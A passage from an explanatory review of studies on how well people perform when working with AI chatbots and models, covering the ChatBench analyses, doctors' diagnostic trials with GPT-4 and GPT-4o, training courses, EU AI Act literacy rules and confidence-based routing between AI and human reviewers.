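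People with higher scores did better with AI, but the scores had no clear relationship with accuracy when people worked alone. The increase in the log-odds of a right answer associated with each extra point was 0.65 larger with AI than without it, with an uncertainty range of 0.02 to 1.26, which barely excludes zero. For people working alone, the estimated increase was 0.40, with a range that includes zero. The difference between the two settings was clearer with a narrower score that ignored greetings and other signs of rapport.

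The theory-of-mind scores come from the messages people sent to the chatbot, so they may partly measure good prompting rather than insight into what the AI knows. When Riedl and Weidmann accounted for the length, spelling and complexity of the messages, the link between the scores and better AI responses became stronger. They also found that people got better responses on questions where their messages showed more theory of mind than usual for them. They accept that none of this establishes a cause. The scores also correlated only weakly (0.22) with the part of people's ability with AI that their ability without it did not predict.

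That part of the ability helped slightly more on questions the AI tended to get right. Skilled users therefore seem to have been better at getting right answers from the chatbot and at accepting them. If they had mainly been correcting the AI's mistakes, the ability should have helped more on questions the AI tended to get wrong.

### Did people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o?

Riedl and Weidmann report that people using GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-4o alone, whose accuracy they put at 71%. Kong and colleagues analyzed part of the same experiment and found that GPT-4o alone was more accurate, at 88.4%, than the people using it, at 85.1%. Both results are correct for the baselines used, which differed between the two analyses.

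Chang and colleagues had tested each model alone 50 times on every question, in more than one format. In the letter-only format, the model had to reply with a single letter. In the free-text format, it received the question and the options with no further instructions, and could write as much as it liked before answering. Riedl and Weidmann's 71% comes from a version of the letter-only format that first showed the model five worked examples.

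| Subject | GPT-4o alone, letter only | GPT-4o alone, free text | People who went straight to GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary mathematics | 74% | 99% | 92% |
| High school mathematics | 49% | 85% | 70% |
| College mathematics | 44% | 73% | 52% |
| Conceptual physics | 96% | 97% | 84% |
| Moral reasoning | 80% | 72% | 79% |
| All 396 questions | 71% | 87% | 78% |

When GPT-4o had to answer with only a letter, it did mathematics without writing down any working and scored 25 to 36 points lower than in free text. Those lower scores matter little to users, because somebody who typed in the whole question would have received a free-text answer. GPT-4o was about nine points less accurate when people used it than when it answered in free text on its own. People using it did better than GPT-4o alone only on moral reasoning, where the seven-point difference could be due to chance.

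Kong and colleagues scored the answers that GPT-4o recommended in the chats themselves, rather than using either format, and 88.4% were correct. They excluded 685 of the 2,884 available chats across both models because the AI never named an answer. Users were presumably least successful at getting help in those chats, so excluding them would explain why the study found a loss of only three points.

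The conflict over GPT-4o can be resolved by using the free-text baseline, which is the right one for deciding whether to put a person between GPT-4o and these questions. On that baseline, GPT-4o does better alone.

It is less clear whether Riedl and Weidmann's finding that people gained even on questions the AI could not solve holds up. On those questions, access to AI raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.80, which would take someone from 40% to about 60%. But they counted a question as unsolvable if the model's accuracy was 50% or less when it answered with only a letter. GPT-4o could solve many of these questions when it was allowed to write out its working, so some people may have copied a right answer. Nobody appears to have repeated the test using the model's accuracy on free-text answers.

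One of their other analyses did use the free-text scores, and it is the best evidence that a conversation can produce something new. It covered questions that the person and the AI were each more likely to get wrong than right. On these questions, people working with AI were 4.6 points more accurate (uncertainty range 0.9 to 8.1) than if they had always followed whichever partner was better at that question. This gain is limited to questions that both partners usually get wrong, and there are fewer of those when the AI is stronger.

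### What happened in the chats

Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 ChatBench conversations in which the person ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o, working alone, had answered correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these chats, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. In most of the chats, the person's first message did not closely copy the question, and many people asked something related but ambiguous. As in the Oxford medical trial, many of the errors arose before the person had a right answer to judge.

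Conversation could also help. Chang and colleagues examined chats about questions that GPT-4o almost never got right alone but that the person using it answered correctly. In 49% of those chats, GPT-4o had given the person the right answer. In about one in ten, counting both models, the AI reached the right answer only after first giving a wrong one or none. A follow-up question can evidently lead a model to correct its answer, or bring out something the exam question did not.

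People added more to Llama, the weaker model, than to GPT-4o. Averaged over all the questions, Llama alone scored 64% in free text and people alone scored 61%. People who went straight to Llama reached 69%, and those who answered on their own first reached 73%, so both groups did better on average than Llama or people alone. With GPT-4o, the team did worse than the AI alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With Llama, it did worse on 39% and better on 44%.

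Most of that advantage came from the moral questions, where people knew more than Llama. People got 79% of them right without any help, while Llama got only 49%. Among people who went straight to Llama, these questions accounted for about nine-tenths of the team's lead over the model. Those people scored 72% on them, so they might have done better still by ignoring Llama on that subject, though the difference from 79% could be chance.

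With stronger models, untrained users can do much better than they would alone and still do worse than the AI by itself. In a 2026 study of novices working on specialist problems, those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

### Advice without a conversation

Riedl and Weidmann compared ChatBench with a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people could not talk to the AI. The AI displayed its answer, its confidence and sometimes an explanation, and the person then gave their own answer. The tasks were judging whether book and beer reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Of the 1,621 participants, 283 worked without the AI.

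| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Team | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Effect of advice when the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Effect of advice when the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

On average, the teams beat both partners on all three tasks. But the gains came entirely from items the program got right. On all 23 items it got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone. The LSAT result may not hold for other LSAT questions, because the study used only 20. When Riedl and Weidmann accounted for the choice of questions, the team's lead over its better partner ranged from −2.1 to +9.9 points.

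They also calculated that a team would score about 97% on the book reviews, 98% on the beer reviews and 86% on the LSAT if it took the program's answer whenever that was right and otherwise answered as well as people do alone. The real teams achieved between 21% and 38% of the possible improvement over whichever partner did better alone.

Riedl and Weidmann conclude that conversation can help where one-way advice fails. This is plausible, since people in a chat can ask for reasons, supply a missing fact or get the AI to try again. But the two experiments aren't a fair comparison. Bansal and colleagues' program always gave the wrong answer on the 23 items, but the chatbot may well have given the person the right answer on a ChatBench question that Riedl and Weidmann counted as unsolvable. The tasks, people and AI systems also differed. A fairer test would give one group of people the same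 wrong answer and let only some of them discuss it with the AI.

### Early experiments with weaker models

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues asked non-experts to answer difficult questions with the help of a language model that was often wrong. They were studying scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Some questions came from MMLU, and others were about long stories that participants had only five minutes to look through. On both sets, people talking to the model did better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

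*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, reexamined the conversations and found a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. Participants averaged 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This would make sense if they answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

That strategy works well with a weak model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and a model gets 60% right, whether or not the person knows them. The team gets all of the 30% and three-fifths of the remaining 70%, for a total of 72%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy gives 96.5%, so the person adds only 1.5 points instead of 12. If the person is right on only 90% of the questions they think they know, the team scores 69% with the weak model, still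 well above the model's own 60%, but 93.5% with the strong one, which is below the 95% that model gets alone.

Recchia and colleagues also conclude that as models improve, people will have less of an advantage from knowing things the model does not. Their evidence for the strategy is only suggestive, since people probably send more messages about harder questions. It also leaves half of the original result unexplained. On the questions about stories, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy, and people without time to read a story would have known few of the answers.

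Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help very little. They asked 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People working alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-3.5 was right on exactly three of the four questions each person received. After chatting with it, people were right 71% of the time, much better than they did alone but significantly below the model's 75%. They fell short of the model even though they had received tips based on the interrogation methods that seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues.

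Each person had one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong when asked directly, and 72 of the 192 people answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In another 40, about one in five of the model's errors, people either got it to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from what it told them. This is good evidence that people without subject knowledge can sometimes find a mistake by questioning the model. They still lost more correct answers than they gained, because they also ended up wrong on about 18% of the questions the model had right, and there were three times as many of those.

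Showing people the model's arguments for both answers before the chat seemed to help with the model's errors. People who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time overall, compared with 69% for those who did not. The 73% was statistically no worse than the accuracy of the model alone.

More time did not solve the problem. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers spend about 20 minutes researching each question online after seeing an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. The freelancers' final answers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also given them research suggestions. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it, which is weak evidence when someone doesn't know where to look.

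### Why an average gain does not make a team reliable

A team that beats both partners on average can still be a bad choice for a particular user. Among the 667 people they studied, Riedl and Weidmann found no one whom AI clearly made worse overall. But they had too few solo answers from each person to detect a modest harm to any individual, and they make no claims about individual users.

People with AI help also miss some questions they would have answered correctly alone. In Riedl and Weidmann's simulations, this happened on 8.6% of all questions with GPT-4o and 12.3% with Llama. Most of the losses with GPT-4o were on questions that Riedl and Weidmann counted the model as able to answer, so a more accurate model would not necessarily prevent them. If the questions were about drug doses, the people who switched from a safe dose to a dangerous one would not benefit from the larger number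 who switched the other way.

Users also differ in how readily they defer to the AI. In the experiment with one-way advice, people's deference varied about half as much on the book reviews as their judgment did, and nearly as much on the other two tasks. Being one standard deviation more deferential than average might raise a user's accuracy from 70% to 83% on the LSAT questions the AI gets right, and lower it from 40% to 24% on those it gets wrong.

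An average can hide this difference completely. Two users might work with an AI that is right 84% of the time. One almost always follows it, and correctly answers 98% of the questions the AI gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong. The other is more skeptical, and the corresponding figures are 88% and 62%. Both users are right about 84% of the time, so they would look equally good in a trial. If they then move to cases where the AI is right only 60% of the time, the deferential user's accuracy falls to 63% and the skeptical user's to 78%. With a new model that is right 95% of the time, the deferential user reaches 94% and the skeptical user only 87%.

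## Which kinds of training help

An untrained user may lack subject knowledge, skill in using AI, or a sense of when they or the AI are likely to be wrong, and training can supply any of these. It can raise team accuracy by teaching users to describe the problem better, so that the AI gives a better answer, or by making them better at choosing which answers to override. A course that only makes people more trusting or more suspicious does neither, and may help or harm accuracy depending on the AI.

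### Subject knowledge

Doctors have the medical knowledge that participants in the Oxford trial lacked, so they should be better at judging a chatbot's diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Other doctors, who didn't know which group each answer came from, gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

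Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. More medical training did not seem to help doctors use GPT-4. Access to it raised scores by an estimated 0.5 points among senior doctors and 3 points among those still in specialist training, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

The trial took place in late 2023 and used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The comparison may also have favored the model. The scoring rewarded a full written explanation, which GPT-4 could produce in seconds, while the doctors spent about nine minutes on each case. The researchers had refined GPT-4's instructions, and clinicians had already selected and summarized the facts of each case. Goh and colleagues suggested that better prompting might have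 helped the doctors. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that none of the proposed explanations, including poor prompts and the dismissal of correct suggestions, was tested.

GPT-4 helped doctors somewhat in other work. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors made decisions about tests and treatment with or without the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes the improvement in that trial as modest.

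Subject knowledge also gives limited protection when the AI is wrong. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the AI's output, but these did not significantly protect them from following its bad advice. The study included no laypeople, so it does not show how much worse people without medical knowledge would have done.

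Evidence from real clinics is more mixed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a review of 1,469 consultations in Kenyan primary care in which a language model advised clinicians. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the consultations, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. The clinicians kept out the other 48, or about 42%, although they may have dropped some for reasons unrelated to the danger. In 118 consultations, the model fully removed an existing risk. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious harm to the AI. A clinician who misses more than half of a model's harmful suggestions is a weak safeguard, but much better than a patient who would miss nearly all of them.

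Klein and Klein (2025), in *The extended hollowed mind*, give a reason to think subject knowledge is necessary, even if it is not sufficient. They argue that people can sense when an answer conflicts with something they know, but that someone with little knowledge of the subject cannot act on that feeling. For example, a patient may find it odd that a chatbot has recommended two painkillers together but not know, as a pharmacist would, whether both contain the same drug. The argument is theoretical, drawing on psychology and brain research, and Klein and Klein did not test it on people using AI.

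### Courses in using AI

The obvious remedy for doctors who get too little from a model despite their medical knowledge is to teach them how to use it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), and his colleagues have run three randomized trials in Pakistan with doctors who had taken a course on this. It covered what language models can and can't do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. The course lasted 20 hours, according to LUMS, but the registered plan for the first trial, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required only 10.

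The trial of access to AI, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, compared doctors who could use GPT-4o with doctors who could not. The planted-error trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave every doctor access to GPT-4o's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious mistakes into the advice on three of the six cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a display meant to help doctors catch such mistakes.

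| Trial | Doctors | AI | What differed between the groups | Average reasoning score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | 58 | GPT-4o | Whether they could use the AI | 71.4% with it, 42.6% without |
| Planted errors | 44 | GPT-4o | Whether the AI's advice contained planted errors | 73.3% with errors, 84.9% without |
| Display | 72 | ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors | Whether a display rated the AI's advice | 7.6 points higher with the display |

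After statistical adjustment, access to GPT-4o added 27.5 points, compared with two in the American trial. Both groups in the access trial had taken the course, and the researchers randomly assigned access to the AI. The 27.5 points therefore measure what the AI adds for doctors with training, and the trial cannot show how doctors without training would have done. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which announces a talk on the trials at a Saudi university, attributes the 27.5 points to "a structured AI literacy intervention", but the trial did not test the effect of the course.

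A comparison of the two countries does hint that the course helped. In the United States, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than unaided doctors, and doctors who used it scored 2 points higher, an eighth of the possible gain. In Pakistan, GPT-4o alone scored about 39 points higher than unaided doctors, and doctors who used it scored 27.5 points higher, about 70% of the possible gain.

The course is only one possible reason for that difference. The Pakistani trial used a newer model, and its unaided doctors scored 42.6%, far below the Americans' 74%. People who do badly alone can gain more by following a good model, as the least able people in ChatBench did. A doctor who copied GPT-4o's answers unchanged would have scored about 83%, higher than the trained doctors did.

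The planted-error trial suggests that some of the trained doctors were following the model fairly closely. Planted errors lowered the trained doctors' reasoning scores by an estimated 14 points and the share of cases in which their leading diagnosis was right by about 18 points. Only half of the cases contained an error. If the errors didn't affect performance on the other half, the drops on the flawed cases were about 28 and 37 points, respectively. These averages also include doctors who never looked at the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

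The 14-point loss is measured against doctors who received correct advice from GPT-4o, although KAUST describes them as doctors without AI. The loss therefore combines the absence of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The trial does not separate these effects or show whether the doctors who received bad advice would have done better with no AI. It also does not show that the course failed. Because no group skipped the course, the 20 hours of training could have reduced the loss, for example from 20 points to 14, or had no effect.

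Other studies of AI courses have similar gaps. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* reports that doctors scored higher on clinical scenarios after a course, but by then they also had AI to help them, and there was no control group. The doctors had volunteered, and the analysis included only those who finished both tests. In *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, researchers gave a randomly chosen group of doctors five minutes of ChatGPT training and let only that group use ChatGPT, so any benefit could come from the training or from ChatGPT itself.

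No one has yet run an experiment in which half of a group of doctors takes the course now and the other half later, and in between, everyone works with the same model on cases that include some of its errors. Until someone does, the Pakistani trials support two narrower conclusions, that doctors with training can gain a great deal from a good model and that they can still be misled by its mistakes after 20 hours of training.

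### Ordinary experience

Most people learn about chatbots by using them rather than by taking a course. Goh and colleagues' trial roughly tests whether that helps, because the doctors reported beforehand how often they used ChatGPT. Access to GPT-4 lowered scores by an estimated 0.5 points among doctors who used ChatGPT less than monthly and raised them by an estimated 5 points among those who used it more often, though the uncertainty on the second estimate ran from −7 to +16. The more frequent users had a median score of 79% with GPT-4, still 13 points below the model alone. GPT-4 may have saved them about 140 seconds per case, compared with 46 for the less frequent users, but chance could explain those figures too.

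This evidence is weak, since only nine of the doctors with GPT-4 were in the group that used ChatGPT more often, and using it twice a month counted as frequent. Heavy use of the models also did not clearly help the novices in the biology trial.

Studies that follow ordinary users tend to overstate the benefit of experience, because people who get poor results stop using the product. Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot at work. Half get a good result on 80% of their tasks and half on 40%, for an average of 60%. After six months, 40 of the more successful people still use it, but only 10 of the others do. Their average is now 72%, although nobody has improved. Anthropic's comparisons of new and experienced Claude Code users have this weakness.

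A user's own impression of their skill is no better as a measure. *Artificial intelligence literacy and associated factors among gastroenterologists in China* found that specialists who used AI often, or had attended training, had higher AI literacy scores. But the specialists rated their own readiness to produce these scores, and the survey did not test whether they made better decisions. Confident people may both rate themselves highly and use AI more.

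Klein and Klein describe how young people who had grown up online were still bad at judging whether a website was credible, and seldom took the simple step of checking what others wrote about its owner. Years of browsing had given them little practice at this because nothing happened when they got it wrong. Chatbot users are in much the same position. They can find out the same evening whether a recipe works, but may not learn for 30 years whether the pension a chatbot recommended was a good choice.

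### Training in reasoning

A different approach is to teach people to think more carefully, whether or not they use AI. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,053 first-year students of economics, management and finance. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI at the time of the study. Unlike the trials with doctors, this one varied both training and access to AI, so it can separate their effects. Of the students, 249 had neither, 256 had only the training, 197 had only ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and 351 had both.

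The training was a short game with 12 two-choice questions and feedback on the answers. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold, and state what would prove it wrong. The others played the same game without the instruction or feedback. Everyone then wrote up to 180 words of advice on how the university could get more alumni to know about and use its merchandise shop. Master's students scored the advice from 1 to 5.

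| Outcome | Training alone | ChatGPT alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score for the advice | No gain, perhaps a slight loss | +0.86 points, from 2.09 |
| Explaining why something would work | +0.55 standard deviations | No clear gain |
| Stating what would prove it wrong | +0.85 standard deviations | No clear gain |
| A coherent chain of causes and effects | +0.15 standard deviations | +0.45 standard deviations |
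| Difference from other students' ideas | Increased | No clear change |

The training clearly changed what students wrote, even when they had ChatGPT. Combining the two did not raise scores further, but it produced advice with a more coherent chain of causes than either did alone. Asirvatham and colleagues take this as a sign that students keep using a skill when a machine could do the work. They may be right, but they had explicitly asked the trained students to use what they had learned, and did not record whether the student or ChatGPT supplied the reasoning.

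Better reasoning did not earn better marks because the scorers did not value it. They tended to give lower marks to advice that explained its mechanisms, set out how it might fail, or differed from everyone else's. A manager with a real shop might well prefer to hear how a plan could fail. In the version of the paper published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, Asirvatham and colleagues call the combination of training and ChatGPT a net benefit, on the grounds that for each outcome at least one of them helped and neither did harm. Students who cared only about their marks might not need the training, since ChatGPT alone did as well.

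The study gives only indirect evidence on whether reasoning training would help people catch an AI's errors. The researchers didn't plant errors in ChatGPT's replies or check whether the students spotted its real ones. They also didn't score ChatGPT alone, so the study can't show whether the students improved its answers or made them worse. And they assigned whole classes to each condition, with only 13 classes in total, so a lively class or a good teacher could account for some of the smaller differences.

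Still, asking what would prove an answer wrong is close to what people need to do when they check a chatbot's answers. If a chatbot tells someone that their headache is due to stress, they could ask which symptoms would point to something worse and compare the list with their own. The training took a few minutes and made students much more likely to ask this kind of question, so it is a good candidate for a trial with real AI errors.

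### Practice on the AI's own errors

These results suggest that people get better at what they practice. The students practiced stating what would prove a claim wrong and then did it more often, but they got no better at writing advice that scorers liked. A lesson in writing prompts should likewise improve users' prompts but do little for how they judge the replies. To get better at that, they probably have to practice judging replies, including wrong ones, and find out after each whether they were right.

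The override rule suggests why general warnings are a poor substitute. In the earlier example, the AI alone got 950 of 1,000 answers right, and a reviewer who corrected 40% of its errors but spoiled 10% of its right answers lowered the total to 875. If a course on the dangers of AI made this reviewer suspicious of everything, they might correct 60% of the errors but spoil 15% of the right answers. The team would gain 10 more corrections but lose about 48 more right answers, lowering the total to about 838.

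Now suppose the reviewer learns where this particular AI goes wrong. It might do badly when a patient takes several drugs, getting 30 of 60 such cases wrong. If the reviewer decides those 60 cases with 80% accuracy and leaves the other 940 to the AI, they get 48 right instead of the AI's 30, and the team gets 968 of the 1,000 cases right. The reviewer handles far fewer cases than before and has learned only which ones to review, without getting any better at medicine.

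Real models seem to have such weak spots, although the evidence in medicine is limited. In the access trial, doctors using GPT-4o outscored GPT-4o alone on 31% of cases. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to have missed. Some of the 31% must be luck, because the doctors would have outscored the AI on a few cases by chance even if they were worse at all of them. If the pattern is real, a course should teach it.

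Feedback after each answer, combined with payment, helped in Shaw and Nave's experiments but did not remove the harm from wrong answers. Medical schools have also begun to introduce practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built web application. No trial discussed here has compared practice on an AI's errors with a general warning or a lesson in prompting, so the case for practice rests mostly on this indirect evidence and the arithmetic.

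Practice has drawbacks. A new model may make different mistakes, and a reviewer who keeps checking for the old ones will override good answers. If an AI's errors follow no pattern, people have nothing to learn from practice. Errors that a trainer plants may be easier to spot than real ones, or differ from them in other ways. In many jobs, feedback arrives late or never, so the trainer would have to collect past cases in which both the AI's answer and the correct answer are known.

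Qazi and colleagues tested a display that gives people some of the same information without their having to learn it. Doctors saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, together with a score and a traffic-light color for its advice on each case. The score was an average from three AI models from different families. Trained doctors did 7.6 points better with the display than without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the display could help them catch errors that remained after training. The trial did not test the general figure and the case ratings separately, but the case ratings probably accounted for most of the improvement.

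The planted errors may have made the display look better than it would in a clinic. The three rating models had not made those errors, so they could detect them fairly easily. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models may well make the same one, and the display would then show a green light.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to make such training a legal duty. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them in their work. Article 4 originally required both to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, weakened this requirement. Providers and deployers must now take measures to help staff, and others who operate AI on their behalf, develop AI literacy. They must consider those people's knowledge and experience and where they will use the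 AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The amending regulation justifies the change by citing the burden on companies, especially small ones, and the variety of organizations the rule covers. It also has the European Commission publish practical examples of how to comply. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. Someone could have all this awareness and still be unable to tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one. Article 4 also does not help someone who asks a chatbot about their own headache, because they are not working for anybody.

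Stricter rules will cover high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment or in medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling overseers to interpret the output, override it, stop the system and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

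The July regulation postponed both requirements without changing their wording. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, an employer in the EU has to do something about AI literacy, but the Act does not yet require the person who oversees a high-risk system to be competent.

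A legal duty to train people doesn't show that training works. The doctors in the planted-error trial had 20 hours of instruction, including how to evaluate AI output, which is probably more than most employers will provide. They would presumably have met the training part of Article 26, yet bad advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. An employer could also comply with Article 4 by giving an annual slide presentation that doesn't affect anyone's decisions. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that there is still limited evidence that governance processes reduce harm to patients. They also cite work arguing that overseers need time to think, authority to decide and a real chance to intervene, none of which a course can provide.

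Legislators often have to act before the evidence is complete, and the lack of an ideal trial would be an odd reason to let untrained people oversee a high-risk system. Article 26 lists competence separately from training, so a certificate of attendance should not be enough. An employer could test competence directly by giving overseers a mixture of right and wrong AI answers and measuring how many of each they change.

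Such a test would have to be long. If an AI is 95% accurate, an overseer who corrects 40% of its errors improves on the AI alone only if they spoil fewer than about 2% of its right answers. To be 95% confident that someone meets that standard, an employer would need to see them review about 140 right answers without changing any. With a 99% accurate AI, the number is about 740. Pooling results from many overseers would require far fewer cases per person, but it would show only whether a course works on average, not whether a particular overseer is competent.

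## Who should have the final word

An overseer who fails such a test could still be useful in a different role. Their employer could let the AI decide, ask the overseer only about cases where the AI is unsure, or have the two answer separately and combine their answers by a fixed rule. Each arrangement demands something different of a person without training:

| Arrangement | Who settles a disagreement | What an untrained person must be able to do |
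| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | The person | Tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones |
| Automation | The AI | Give the AI the facts it needs |
| Routing | The AI when it is confident, otherwise the person | Do better than the AI on the cases it finds hard |
| Separate answers | A fixed rule, such as a majority vote | Answer the question without help |

Most experiments so far used the first arrangement, in which people have to judge the AI's answer, and they were bad at it. Routing and separate answers mostly remove that task, but people then have to know something about the question themselves.

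### Routing by confidence

Routing sends each case to the person or the AI, depending on which is more likely to be right. The usual signal is the AI's own confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this on 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written in reply to users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate, and it worked as follows:

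1. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated the sentence. It did this 50 times.
2. The most common rating became the AI's answer, and the share of usable ratings that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. If 45 out of 50 agreed, the confidence was 0.90.
3. If the confidence was above a threshold of 0.62, the AI's answer stood.
4. Otherwise the sentence went to several people recruited online, who had no particular skill in fact-checking, and their majority rating became the final answer.

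The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. A single person averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences at or below the threshold, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences gained about 30 right answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The gain from routing is the share of cases handed to people multiplied by their lead over the AI on those cases. Here that is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. People's accuracy on the other cases doesn't affect the gain, so a group that is clearly worse than the AI overall can still improve the result.

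Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI help for people working on the hard sentences. A single person was right 69.3% of the time without help, and 73.3% when shown the search results and quotations the AI had found but not its verdict. This evidence made people more accurate when the AI's own answer was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Giving people the hard sentences with just the search results and quotations, and again taking the majority answer, brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

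These figures probably overstate the improvement a little. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result. They also let people who had taken part before join the round that produced the 91.3%, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In a later round, when raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the fullest display, which included the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

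### When the AI is confidently wrong

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Yuzheng Xu and colleagues, tested routing on a much wider range of questions, including hard science, long documents and the detection of deception, and found almost no benefit. GPT-5-mini alone got 68.9% of the 952 test questions right, the majority vote of three people got 49.9%, and the best routing rule got 69.3%. The rule's gain over GPT-5-mini is about four questions, which could easily be chance. Unlike Jain and colleagues, Xu and colleagues set their thresholds on separate questions. Shi and colleagues tried 260 routing set-ups, which lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on average.

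A router could add little accuracy because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. A perfect router would have reached 77.8%, and the actual router captured about a twentieth of the potential gain. The questions where the AI had low confidence were mostly hard for everybody. On the 122 questions where it was least confident, unaided people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%.

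High confidence was also a poor guide on the deception questions, where the AI was about as likely to be more confident in a wrong answer as in a right one. In one set of 60 deception questions, people did about as well as the AI. They tended to notice social manipulation, while the AI tended to notice technical threats. A router that considered the type of question might have used that difference.

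Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and a router sends the 100 least confident ones to a person who gets 75 of them right. If those 100 include 40 of the AI's 50 errors, the AI alone would have got 60 of them right, so using the person's answers raises the total to 965. If the AI is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, the 100 cases will include only about five of its errors. The AI alone would have got about 95 of them right, so using the person's answers lowers the total to about 930.

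A more accurate AI's confidence is not necessarily a better guide to which decisions it should hand over. In *System Switch* (2026), fast AI models playing a game handed their least confident decisions to a slower model. Among the fast models with no training on the task, the two most accurate did no better with this method than when the decisions to hand over were chosen at random.

Asking an AI the same question 50 times will not reveal an error that it makes every time. Missing facts can also cause such errors. The person with diabetes who typed only that they were throwing up would probably have got "stomach bug" all 50 times. That answer is right for most people who send such a message, so even if the AI's high confidence were perfectly calibrated, the router would never pass the case on.

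Routing also needs a suitable person to receive the hard cases. Jain and colleagues' raters could look things up, and several of them rated each sentence. Someone with chest pain, alone with a chatbot, is a poor choice to decide the case when the chatbot's confidence is low, so it should go to a doctor.

### The MIT fact-checking experiments

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, directly compared routing with advice and automation. Members of the public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and about two-thirds were. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers had adjusted these estimates to match its actual record. GPT-4o had no internet access, but the participants did and reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements.

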